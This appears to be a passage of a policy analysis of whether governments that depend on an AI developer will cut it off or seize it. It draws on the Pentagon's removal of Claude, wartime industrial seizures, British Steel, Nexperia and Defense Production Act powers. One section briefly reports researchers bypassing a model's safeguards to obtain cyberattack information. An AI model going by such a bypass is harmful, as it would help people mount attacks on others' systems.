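### Demand for Mythos

While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. On 7 April the company announced that it would deploy Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies beforehand, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei discussed possible cooperation with White House officials. Lin cited news reports from around that time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were starting to deploy it.

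The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so one part of the department was adopting Anthropic's new model a few weeks after another had ordered the old one removed. Lin thought that nobody who really suspected Anthropic of planning sabotage would have discussed such work with it.

In June, agencies' technology leaders complained that the White House had not told them how to obtain and use Mythos, according to *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that two weeks later, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of White House limits.

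Mythos gave the government a reason to keep dealing with Anthropic, much as the chemical companies in Thomas and Worrall's account always had something new to offer. A single release can apparently restore some of a developer's value to a government, even during a bitter dispute. But the officials who wanted Mythos did not control access to it, so their interest got Anthropic a hearing at the White House without guaranteeing it a place on the NSA's networks.

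### Why Claude was easier to remove than SpaceX

In 2025 the administration found most of SpaceX's contracts too important to cancel. In 2026 it expected that removing Claude would cause serious disruption, but it went ahead. The quality of the substitutes probably explains much of the difference. SpaceX's rivals would have needed years to take over its work, while Anthropic's were only slightly behind. Several of Anthropic's rivals had signed agreements for classified work by May.

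A new model can also run in existing data centres, whereas Lockheed had to convert a launch pad before it could replace Boeing in California. If two services were worth the same each month, but one took three years to replace and the other seven months, the government's exposure to losing the first would be about five times as high.

SpaceX also has to carry out each launch itself, so if it stops, the next satellite stays on the ground. Anthropic had already delivered a model that could keep working without the company's help, so the government could start a dispute with Anthropic and still use the model for several months.

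The two cases differed in more than replacement time. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, but Anthropic kept its two exclusions, so the Pentagon still had a reason to act. Punishing Anthropic could also give the Pentagon leverage over other suppliers, a benefit with no obvious equivalent in Musk's case. The department was negotiating the same any-lawful-use clause with OpenAI, Google and xAI, and Axios observed that its treatment of Anthropic would set the tone for those talks. If the threat made these three companies more compliant, cutting off Anthropic could be worthwhile even if it did the department serious harm.

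### Whether dependence failed, delayed the removal or caused it

The simplest interpretation is that dependence failed to protect Anthropic. The government relied on Claude for classified work and stopped using it even though officials said that leaving would be painful. This is strong evidence against the claim that a government will never cut off a developer it depends on. It is weaker evidence about how much dependence matters to officials, because they may hardly have considered it. Before deciding what to do about SpaceX, the administration asked agencies for scorecards. By contrast, Lin found that the entire official justification for acting against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum by Michael, which he finished three days after the public announcement. The record contained no discussion of milder measures.

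Dependence on Claude delayed its removal. The president gave every agency the same order about Anthropic, and the agencies that used Claude lightly dropped it in days, while the Pentagon took about seven months. That gap is hard to explain except by how much each agency had built on Claude. But the delay mainly protected the Pentagon. Anthropic kept a customer a little longer, but meanwhile more than a hundred businesses contacted it with worries about the government's actions. It estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, many times the value of its Pentagon agreement.

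Some supporters of the government think dependence helped cause the clash. A developer's conditions are more alarming to an army that relies heavily on its model. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) argues that a company cannot expect to benefit from being embedded in military systems and also keep a private veto over lawful operations. His institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Hegseth expressed the same concern more angrily when he wrote that Big Tech would never hold American troops "hostage".

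The timing only partly fits this explanation. Anthropic's two exclusions had been in its terms for about two years, and the department had kept expanding its use of Claude without treating the exclusions as a security risk. The dispute began over GenAI.mil, where nobody was using Claude yet, and the department demanded the same clause from companies it didn't rely on for classified work. Hegseth's policy on contract terms can therefore explain the demand on its own. Dependence better explains why the department responded to Anthropic's refusal with threats and a designation when it could have left Claude off the new portal.

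Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute", because any supplier might fall behind the others. The department has since divided its work among several developers, which should make it quicker to remove any one of them.

The case provides less evidence about takeovers because the Pentagon had nearly equivalent models within reach. It distrusted Anthropic enough to consider compelling its service, and Michael's memorandum rated the withholding risk very high, which in the simple model makes a takeover more attractive. But the department could change suppliers, so it didn't need to own Anthropic to keep its classified systems running.

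## Essential suppliers that governments took over

The Pentagon had substitutes for Claude, but governments without a substitute for an essential supplier have sometimes taken control of it to keep its work going.

Most of the American examples come from the two world wars. Justice Felix Frankfurter listed them in an appendix to his opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the 1952 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. For most seizures, the appendix gives the dates, the reason and the changes the government made.

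### The First World War

President Wilson took over the railroads on 28 December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the war. The railroads had been carrying supplies to the eastern ports faster than ships could take them away, and loaded freight cars were blocking the yards. The companies competed and were slow to share equipment. Frankfurter's appendix also mentions labour difficulties. The Army had no other way to move so many men and supplies across the country, and nobody could have built a second rail network before the war ended.

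The government raised wages and changed how the railroads operated. It paid the owners rent based on their earlier earnings and returned the lines on 1 March 1920, almost 16 months after the armistice.

The US government took over the factory of Smith & Wesson, which made revolvers for the Army, in September 1918. The company had refused to accept a ruling by the National War Labor Board, which settled wartime disputes between employers and workers. A government corporation ran the factory until the end of January 1919 and stopped the company's discrimination against union members.

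The Army also seized plants whose owners failed to deliver. Liberty Ordnance was short of money and did not complete a contract for 75-millimetre guns, so the government gave its plant to the American Can Company to run. Mosler Safe and another manufacturer lost their plants for failing to fill compulsory orders.

### The seizures from 1941

North American Aviation built military aircraft at a plant in Inglewood, near Los Angeles. Its workers went on strike on 5 June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War. On 9 June, President Roosevelt's *Executive Order 8773* (1941) directed the War Department to take over the plant and run it. The strike ended the next day. The government returned the plant on 2 July, after the company and the union had agreed on a wage increase.

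Many more seizures followed. Frankfurter's appendix has 50 entries for seizures connected with labour disputes up to Japan's surrender in August 1945, and eight for seizures with other causes. In *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, Waxman and Weitzman (2020) also count more than four dozen in labour disputes, but note that Roosevelt's administration disliked the method. The number of businesses seized was much larger, because a single entry can cover all the country's coal mines or most of its railroads.

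The appendix records no work stoppage in ten of the 50 cases labelled "labour dispute". In most of these ten, the employer had rejected terms recommended by the War Labor Board, and the government took over the plant to impose them. Employers could also provoke a seizure after a strike had begun. In October 1941, 2,100 soldiers with machine guns and fixed bayonets took over the Air Associates factory in New Jersey. According to Time, Roosevelt had concluded that the company's president was defying the government's mediators. The government then gave the strikers their jobs back in place of the company's replacement workers.

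The eight other seizures are closer to the problem of an unreliable supplier.

| Supplier | Reason for the seizure | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Grand River Dam Authority, Oklahoma | The state had defaulted on loan interest, and the project was late | Replaced the managers and finished the project |
| Brewster Aeronautical | Poor management and late deliveries of military aircraft | Installed a new board and officers |
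| Triumph Explosives | Payments of $1.4 million to procurement officers, presumably bribes | Installed a new board and prosecuted former officials |
| Howarth Pivoted Bearings | Poor management | Had people chosen by the Navy run the plant |
| Remington Rand's plant in Southport | Late and defective parts for bombsights | Had people chosen by the Navy supervise the work |
| Los Angeles Shipbuilding | High costs and late production | Hired another shipbuilder to run the yard |
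| York Safe & Lock | Poor management and late deliveries | Ran the company, and transferred part of it to another manufacturer |
| Lord Manufacturing | Refusal to deliver at prices set by the Navy | Had people chosen by the Navy run the company |

Lord Manufacturing is probably the closest parallel to a developer that rejects a government's terms. The company could make what the Navy wanted, but would not sell at the Navy's price. In *Executive Order 9493*, Roosevelt (1944) told the Navy to return the company once the Navy was satisfied that the owners would run it consistently with the war effort. The Navy kept control for ten months, until the war was over.

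### How a seizure worked

A seizure usually changed who was formally in charge, but the same people kept doing the work. An officer arrived with the president's order and took possession for the government. The managers then ran the plant on the government's behalf, and the workers went back to their jobs. Truman's administration planned to run the steel mills the same way in 1952. According to the US Supreme Court's summary of the case, the commerce secretary told the companies' presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States.

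The bearings maker Cleveland Graphite Bronze is a typical example. A strike began there on 31 August 1944, and the Army took control in early September. Frankfurter's appendix dates the end of the strike to the day of the seizure, less than a week after it began. But the Army stayed for about two months, until November, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*. By then the union had agreed to take the original grievance to arbitration.

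When the managers were the problem, the government replaced them or brought in another company. Managing the plants became a substantial job for the armed forces. Ohly's *Industrialists in olive drab* is the Army's history of how its officers ran private industries in emergencies.

Congress often let the government seize a plant only if its owner refused an order or its production was interrupted. Under a 1940 law, the president could take a plant whose owner refused to fill a government order or to give it priority. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 extended this power to plants where a labour dispute threatened the war effort, and required the government to return them within 60 days of restoring their productive efficiency. Roosevelt had sometimes seized plants without a law authorising it. Frankfurter counted 12 seizures before the 1943 Act and found that existing law had authorised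 only three.

A strike affects the customer in the same way as a company's refusal, so it also raises p, the withholding risk. If a strike would stop all production, p is 1. If everyone returns to work once the government takes possession, k is close to 0. When both are true, the whole value of the government's exposure counts in favour of a takeover. Few companies were as vulnerable to seizure as a wartime supplier whose workers would work for the government but not on their employer's terms.

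### Rolls-Royce and Lockheed in 1971

A supplier can also become unreliable because it runs out of money. In 1968 Rolls-Royce agreed to develop a new jet engine, the RB211, at a fixed price for the TriStar airliner made by the American company Lockheed. Development cost far more than Rolls-Royce had expected. On 4 February 1971 the company went into receivership, which meant that an outsider took control of its assets to recover money for its creditors.

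Rolls-Royce also made the engines for much of the Royal Air Force and for many foreign air forces and airlines. These customers would need spare parts and repairs for years. They could not easily switch to another company's engines, because an aircraft usually needs extensive redesign to take a different one. Rolls-Royce had bought its main British rival in 1966, so Britain had no other manufacturer of large jet engines.

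Edward Heath's Conservative government had come to power promising not to rescue failing companies, but within weeks of Rolls-Royce's collapse it set up a state-owned company to buy the engine business from the receiver. Engine production continued, and the first TriStar with RB211 engines entered airline service in 1972. Rolls-Royce's car business was sold in 1973, but the state kept the engine business until 1987.

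The collapse also endangered Lockheed, which had no other engine for the TriStar and had already lost heavily on military contracts. The American government depended on Lockheed for missiles and military aircraft. It guaranteed up to $250 million of new bank loans to the company rather than taking it over. Congress approved the guarantee in August 1971, by one vote in the Senate. Lockheed repaid the loans, and the government lost no money.

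The two companies needed different kinds of help. Lockheed was still in business, and its banks would lend it more if somebody else took the risk. A guarantee kept the company going without disturbing its managers or engineers. Rolls-Royce had already failed, and its contract with Lockheed committed it to selling engines at a loss. A loan to the old company would have left this contract in place. The British government avoided most of the old liabilities by buying the business from the receiver, and the new company negotiated a higher price with Lockheed.

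The United States also had more alternatives than Britain. If Lockheed had gone bankrupt, a court could have let its military work continue, and other American companies could have competed for later orders. Treasury Secretary John Connally defended the guarantee largely as a way to save jobs. Britain had nobody else to maintain its engines. This fits the idea that a government is more likely to take ownership of a supplier that is harder to replace. But Britain was also much more used to public ownership, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was due to dependence.

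In the model's terms, the loan guarantee lowered the withholding risk without causing any takeover loss. A government that can reduce the risk this way has little reason to buy the company. But a guarantee only works if the owners want to stay in business, and British Steel's owners did not.

### British Steel

British Steel's plant at Scunthorpe is one of the few sites in Britain that can still make steel from iron ore, and one of Europe's main producers of railway rails. In spring 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, planned to close the blast furnaces because the plant was losing money. Blast furnaces are hard to restart once cooled, so the government had little time. Ministers offered to pay for raw materials while talks continued but could not agree terms with Jingye.

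The government recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April 2025 to pass the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which let ministers tell British Steel how to use its assets (AJ Bell, *British Steel could be nationalised within days; royal assent granted*). Jingye still owned the shares, but officials moved into the plant and the government paid to keep it running. In July 2026 Jingye said that Parliament had passed the law in just six hours and that the law had deprived Jingye of all control, management and economic benefit (statement published by AAP).

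The government was still using these emergency powers in February 2026, when the industry minister told Parliament that officials at Scunthorpe were ensuring uninterrupted steel production and monitoring how the company spent public money (McDonald, 2026). The minister repeated this in May.

The government first kept British Steel's furnaces running without owning the company, then took full ownership 15 months after the first law, once talks with Jingye had failed. The Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act became law on 15 July 2026, and British Steel entered public ownership the next day, according to Railway Pro's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry*.

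Keeping the plant open was expensive. The Chemical Engineer's *British Steel is now owned by the public* reports that Jingye put its own costs at around £700,000 a day, while Britain's National Audit Office found in March 2026 that the government was spending around £1.3 million a day. The two figures may not cover the same expenses. At £1.3 million a day, the government would spend about £475 million a year.

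Compensation is still in dispute. Jingye says the government refused to pay reasonable compensation because it considered British Steel to have "no value". A state can take over a company that is worth very little cheaply, even if running it is expensive. The owners of a profitable supplier would have a much stronger claim to compensation, which would raise C in the model.

### Nexperia

The Dutch government's intervention at Nexperia in 2025 had a worse result. Nexperia makes basic semiconductors for cars and consumer electronics. It is based in the Netherlands but belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. The government feared that Nexperia's chief executive would move technology and production capacity to China, leaving Europe without a reliable supply in an emergency.

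On 30 September the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. The Netherlands had never used this law, which came into force in 1952, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The order froze changes to Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business activities and staff for one year. The minister could block or reverse harmful decisions, but ordinary production could continue (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

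The order let the state veto important decisions but did not make it the company's owner or manager. In a separate case, members of Nexperia's board asked an Amsterdam court to investigate the company. In October the court suspended the chief executive and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) denies that the government was responsible for either measure. Together, the order and the court's decisions took control of Nexperia from Wingtech without transferring the company to the state.

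China then banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, where the company assembled and tested many of its chips. CMS, another law firm, links this ban to a chip shortage and a production crisis across the world's car industry. Nexperia could still make silicon wafers in Europe, but it could not turn enough of them into finished chips without its Chinese operations. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after issuing it. By then, China had begun to allow some exports again.

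The suspension did not restore Wingtech's control. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation and kept its own measures in place. Vimal's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe* (2026) reports that there was no sign of a new chip shortage at that time. Global Times' *Wingtech expresses strong dissatisfaction with Amsterdam Enterprise Chamber’s latest ruling* (2026) reports Wingtech's complaint that the court had still not restored its shareholder rights.

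Of these cases, Nexperia best supports the claim that dependence makes a takeover dangerous. The Dutch government's intervention caused a shortage of the chips it was supposed to secure. In the model, k, the loss from a takeover, was high because an essential part of the business was in a country whose government could retaliate. But the Dutch government still intervened, and a high k only protects a company if officials recognise it beforehand.

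### How far these cases count against the claim

The main cases differ considerably in what the state took and how long it kept it.

| Supplier | Interruption the government feared | What it took | How long | Did output continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American railroads | Congestion and labour trouble | Operating control | 26 months | Yes |
| Smith & Wesson | A labour dispute | Operating control | 4½ months | Yes, under a government corporation |
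| North American Aviation | A strike already under way | Possession of one plant | 23 days | Yes, once the strike ended the next day |
| Rolls-Royce | The end of engine production and repairs | Ownership of the engine business | 16 years | Yes |
| British Steel | Closure of the blast furnaces | Control, then ownership | Since April 2025 | Yes |
| Nexperia | Loss of production and technology to China | A veto over important decisions | 7 weeks | Only partly, because China stopped exports |

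Most of the Second World War seizures were attempts to settle labour disputes, and many ended quickly. The government held several machine shops in Toledo, Ohio, for two days. Owners usually kept legal title to their property, so these seizures were much less serious for them than what happened to Jingye. In the 1952 US Supreme Court case, Justice William Douglas similarly wrote that only a permanent taking of the steel industry would amount to nationalisation, although the government would have to pay compensation for a temporary one too.

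The wartime cases are therefore weak evidence that a government will permanently expropriate an essential supplier, but much stronger evidence that depending on a supplier does not prevent a government from taking operating control of it. Some owners lost control for years. The government ran S. A. Woods, a machinery maker in Boston, from August 1942 to August 1945, although the appendix records no strike there. In peacetime, the conservatorship of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac has lasted well over a decade.

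A short takeover can also change the terms on which a company works. North American Aviation's owners got their plant back only after agreeing to a wage increase. A government that objected to one condition in a supplier's contract might likewise want control only until it had removed that condition.

Some of the seizures had little to do with dependence. Montgomery Ward was a retailer and mail-order company, and soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office in April 1944 after he defied the War Labor Board. The armed forces did not rely on its shops as they relied on North American's aircraft. But if one prominent employer could ignore the Board, others might do the same, and unions might abandon their promise not to strike during the war. In the model, the benefit of preventing this belongs in G, the gains from control other than a secure service.

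The list of seizures also leaves out the essential suppliers that governments left alone. More than 18,000 American corporations received major war contracts between 1940 and 1944, and most never lost control of their plants. Dependence alone was not enough to cause a takeover. The government usually acted after another problem, such as a strike, a refusal or a failure to deliver.

A factory can also often run without the people who designed its products. In 1941, the plans and machines were already in the building, and thousands of workers knew how to use them. But new managers could not rescue every manufacturer. Brewster Aeronautical continued to have serious production problems after the government replaced its board, and the Navy cancelled its remaining aircraft contracts in 1944.

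Rolls-Royce depended much more on its designers, because its RB211 engine was unfinished when the company collapsed. Stanley Hooker, one of Britain's best-known engine designers, came out of retirement to lead the state-owned company's work on the engine's technical problems. The takeover succeeded partly because it let the engineers finish a project that would otherwise have ended. They might have been less willing to stay if the state had taken over a healthy company against their wishes.

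## What a government would gain and lose by taking over an AI developer

A government that took over an AI developer could keep some parts of the company running as easily as a wartime aircraft plant. Other parts would depend on people staying to finish their work, as Rolls-Royce's RB211 engine did. The takeover loss, k, therefore depends on which parts the government needs.

### The parts of a developer

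| Part | Could the state hold it? | Could it run it? | Could it improve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Yes, they are files | Yes, with some engineers and enough chips | A little, through further training |
| Computing capacity | Partly, because cloud companies own much of it | Yes, if those companies cooperate | Only by obtaining more chips |
| Customer services | Yes, but customers can leave | Yes, at least at first | Only with the product staff |
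| Research staff | No, they can resign | It could direct those who stayed | By recruiting, which is slow |
| The next model | Only the code, plans and unfinished training runs | Not until somebody finishes it | Only with capable researchers |

Model weights are the easiest part of an AI developer to take, but the government may already have the models it needs. The Pentagon kept using its installed copy of Claude while it prepared substitutes, so taking over Anthropic would have added little to its existing classified work. The government would have gained Anthropic's newer models, the code used to train them and the researchers' records of what they had tried. Another team would need those records to continue the research.

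How much computing capacity a government would gain depends on the developer. Anthropic rents much of its capacity from cloud companies such as Amazon and Google, so a government that took it over would mostly acquire contracts and large bills. SpaceX and Google own huge data centres, but a government could hardly take over either company's AI business without also dealing with SpaceX's rocket business or Google's search engine.

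Customers pay for the developer's research, and foreign banks and ministries might stop sending confidential documents to a company run by the American government. If they left, the government would have to replace the revenue with taxpayers' money or accept slower progress on the next model.

### What the government could compel without ownership

A government can obtain some of these things by ordering a private company to provide them. In the United States, the main legal basis for such orders is Title I of the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein notes that President Biden had already applied the Act to AI, but only to demand information from developers, and under a different title. Biden's order, since rescinded, makes it harder to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but it doesn't settle which Title I orders a court would uphold.

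The legally safest order is one that requires a company to supply an existing product to the government before its other customers. Agencies regularly place such orders for defence supplies, including software. An AI developer would have to give the government priority access to its ordinary commercial model. That would help a ministry short of computing capacity, but it would not remove a restriction the ministry disliked.

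The government's power to order the same model on different terms is more doubtful. In the Anthropic dispute, the government could have argued that Claude without contractual restrictions was the same product, with the same weights and abilities. The Act also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Anthropic could have replied that the restrictions were part of its service and that it sold no version without them. Federal regulations let a company reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government. But presidents have barely used that power since the Korean War, so there is little precedent.

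An order to retrain the model would be the hardest to defend, because the regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply, and a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but courts have recently been sceptical when officials found very large powers in ambiguous laws. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of those requests, but the FBI was relying on a much vaguer law, so the government would start from a stronger position under the Act. A developer might also argue that training a model is a form of expression, and that the First Amendment protects the developer from having to express values it rejects, a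 question the courts have not settled.

The Pentagon never tested any of this because, according to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of the week in which Hegseth made it. Rozenshtein thinks that if the government had issued an order, Anthropic would have complied under protest, because disobeying is a crime, and immediately asked a court to block the order.

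If a government lawfully orders a company to retrain a model, it can punish the company for refusing, but it can't easily tell whether unwilling researchers are doing their best work. Compulsion can therefore cause some of the same losses as a takeover. It works best for a finished product, which the company can hand over with little further effort.

### The Act's uncertain future

Since Rozenshtein wrote, Congress has passed a stopgap funding law that moves the Defense Production Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The text in the Congressional Record (2026) makes no other change to the Act, so the legal doubts about AI are the same as they were in February.

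At the end of November, lawmakers were discussing another stopgap that would last until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). It could extend the Act again, as the last one did. If the powers lapsed, agencies could not issue new contracts with priority ratings, though the law firm Haynes Boone argued during an earlier lapse that agencies could still place priority orders under some existing contracts.

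A larger revision, the DPA Modernization Act, would let the president use the priority powers only for a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service reports that a House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but that nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. A proposal submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have attached the revision to the annual defence bill. The new condition might give a developer little protection, since the president can declare a national emergency himself.

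Congress has shown less interest in writing rules for disputes like Anthropic's. In March, Representative Sam Liccardo proposed an amendment to the bill in response to the Pentagon's threats. It failed in committee, with support split along party lines, according to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026). One Republican opponent said Congress had not yet worked out what to do about AI in general.

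### The restriction on Fable 5

In June 2026 the government took control of the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 without using the Defense Production Act or buying shares in the company. Anthropic had released the model to customers worldwide on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then used it to get information about how to carry out a cyberattack, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

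On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users.

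Anthropic obeyed the directive the same day, but objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had seen a demonstration in which someone bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and found a few minor software flaws, all previously known. It argued that other public models could find them too, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

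The government allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Four days later it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to an older, weaker model. According to DW, it had also agreed to look for and address security risks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* says that Anthropic apparently had to accept the conditions to get back online, but that the politics behind the reversal remain unclear.

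The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI. The directive also weakens one motive for a takeover, because a government that can withdraw a commercial AI model in an afternoon and obtain changes to it within three weeks does not need to own the company to control its releases. In the formal model, this reduces G.

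Export controls can stop a developer from supplying someone, but they can't make it supply the government or build a model that officials want. They may be enough for a government worried mainly about dangerous releases, but not for one worried that its own service will stop.

### Whether the staff would stay

A government that took over an AI developer would probably lose the most through staff leaving. New managers could read the code, but without them they might not know which experiments had failed, why a training run had become unstable or which odd results deserved attention.

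The best historical evidence comes from OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Within three days, most of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him, and the number of signatories soon passed 700. Microsoft had offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the old board left.

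OpenAI's board had the legal authority to choose the chief executive, but could not use it without risking the loss of most of the company's employees. A government that replaced a developer's leaders would face the same problem. But the letter was only a threat, and nobody found out how many employees would have left. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want the crisis over. They also knew that a company with plenty of chips was ready to hire them all.

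A government could make leaving less attractive by raising pay, keeping the existing managers or pressing competitors not to hire the staff. It could also win over the company's leaders before it acted, since employees who would follow an executive out of the company might also follow that executive into public service. A negotiated purchase would therefore probably have a much lower k than a seizure. Employees who opposed military work on principle might leave in either case. Thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven even though their own managers had chosen the contract.

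Some employees would have to stop work even if they wanted to stay. The June directive briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models. If a government moved a developer's research onto classified systems, anyone who couldn't get a security clearance would lose access for much longer. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, so the government could lose part of the team through its own security rules.

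### If AI does more of the research

This protection weakens as AI takes over more of the researchers' work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A state that seized a developer might lose researchers to resignation, but it would keep the agents along with the weights.

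OpenAI's agents still have important gaps, succeeding at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users. These tasks took a few hours, so the results are weak evidence of whether agents could manage a project lasting months. People also have to choose the research tasks and notice wrong answers. If those people leave first, the agents may produce a great deal of work that nobody can judge.

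Automation could still change who has to stay. If a developer needs a thousand researchers, a mass resignation can leave it unable to build the next model. If 50 people and a large number of agents can do the same work, the government has to persuade only those 50 to stay, and it can afford to pay them extremely well. But each of them would be harder to replace. Whether k rises or falls depends on whether other experts could do those jobs.

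The agents also need chips. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, so a government that seized a developer's weights but lost the developer's computing contracts would miss out on much of the benefit of automation.

### Compensation and the shares that carry control

A takeover could be very expensive. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of public trading, 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. By 4 December, Fortune reported, the shares were about 45% above their offer price, which implies a value of around $2.2 trillion. By comparison, the Defense Department's 2027 budget request for Defense Production Act programmes was about $30 billion.

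The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes. Porcaro suggests the government might be able to pay far less than Anthropic's market value by taking only the shares that control the company.

He begins with an imaginary company that has 100 million shares worth $2 each. Taking all of them would cost the government $200 million, but it could appoint the board with 51%, which would cost $102 million. Taking 51% of Anthropic's ordinary shares would not give the government this power, because all the ordinary shares together carry less than half of the votes. A company belonging to the founders owns a "Class F" share with 50.1% of the voting power, and a "Class T" share lets a trust appoint a majority of the board. Neither share carries a claim on Anthropic's profits or assets.

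Porcaro argues that a government holding both shares would effectively control Anthropic. The government would have to pay something for them because control is valuable, but perhaps only a small fraction of the market price. American courts generally base compensation on what the owner has lost, and the trust and the founders' company would lose no right to profits.

The ordinary shareholders would keep their shares and might have a weak claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its stated public purpose ahead of profit. It has also warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests. A government could argue that investors accepted this risk when they bought the shares.

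Porcaro acknowledges that shareholders would sue, engineers could leave and the market would react. A court might also be sceptical of such a novel method, and nobody knows what price the court would set. The owners could argue that the president needed approval from Congress, as the steel companies successfully did in 1952. In his simpler example, minority shareholders might claim that the government had effectively taken their property too, especially if it destroyed the value of their shares. He thinks their case would be weaker if the government ran the business much as before.

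The Supreme Court's 1949 decision in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* gives such shareholders some support. The Army had taken over a laundry in Omaha during World War II, and the Court held that the owners could claim compensation for the lost value of their customer relationships. A government that seized Anthropic's control shares and drove away its customers might face a similar claim for a much larger sum.

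The method of takeover would also affect whether staff stayed. If the government took only the control shares, employees would keep their ordinary shares and so have a financial reason to keep the company successful. If it bought everyone out, they would receive cash and could more easily afford to leave. Taking only the control shares might therefore reduce k as well as C, the other drawbacks of a takeover, as long as the share price didn't collapse first.

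Other developers have separated ownership from control in different ways. A nonprofit holds 26% of OpenAI but appoints its entire board. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, founders and other leaders hold a class of shares with ten votes each. Porcaro thinks such companies may also be cheaper to seize than their market value suggests, though he doesn't expect a seizure soon.

### How long the protection lasts

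A government that relies on a developer's installed software has a reason not to cut the developer off, but it could take over the developer and keep running the software. The developer's staff and future models give more protection against a takeover, because the government may lose them.

The loss from a takeover can grow with time. Suppose the defence ministry from the earlier examples gets a service worth $1 billion a month from Larkfield and estimates p, the withholding risk, at 0.3. After a takeover the existing model still works, but everyone who could improve it leaves. Each month the frozen model is worth another 4% less than an updated one would have been, so the ministry loses nothing in the first month, $40 million in the second and $80 million in the third. If the remaining staff and their AI agents could instead improve the model at three-quarters of the old pace, these losses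 would be a quarter as large.

| Progress after the takeover | Replacement time | Takeover loss | k | (p − k)E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | $0.8 billion | 0.12 | +$1.3 billion |
| None | 24 months | $11.0 billion | 0.46 | −$3.8 billion |
| Three-quarters of the old pace | 7 months | $0.2 billion | 0.03 | +$1.9 billion |
| Three-quarters of the old pace | 24 months | $2.8 billion | 0.12 | +$4.4 billion |

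Dependence discourages a takeover only when the ministry would need the frozen model for a long time and nobody could improve it. The calculation probably understates p over two years, because a supplier has more opportunities to refuse or build unwanted limits into later versions. The calculation also assumes the old model keeps working, which requires at least some engineers to stay.

A developer can lose the protection it gets from installed software in about seven months, judging by the Pentagon's removal of Claude. The protection it gets from its research team lasts longer if the team keeps producing better models. Anthropic went from a limited preview of Mythos in April to a worldwide release of Fable 5 in June. At that speed, a developer that fell behind its competitors for a year would probably have little protection left. A mass resignation would end the protection in days, because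 leaving the company alone would no longer keep the team together.

A government facing an emergency may care very little about the next model. If it needs a working system for three months and the existing one is good enough, it can take over the company and worry about the researchers later.

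## National-champion status and government shareholdings

A government may also protect a company because of its economic importance, even if no agency uses its products. A national champion is a firm the state supports because it regards the firm's success as a national interest. The state may help the company get chips and electricity, approve its building plans quickly or promote its exports. In return, it usually expects the company to invest at home and cooperate with national policy.

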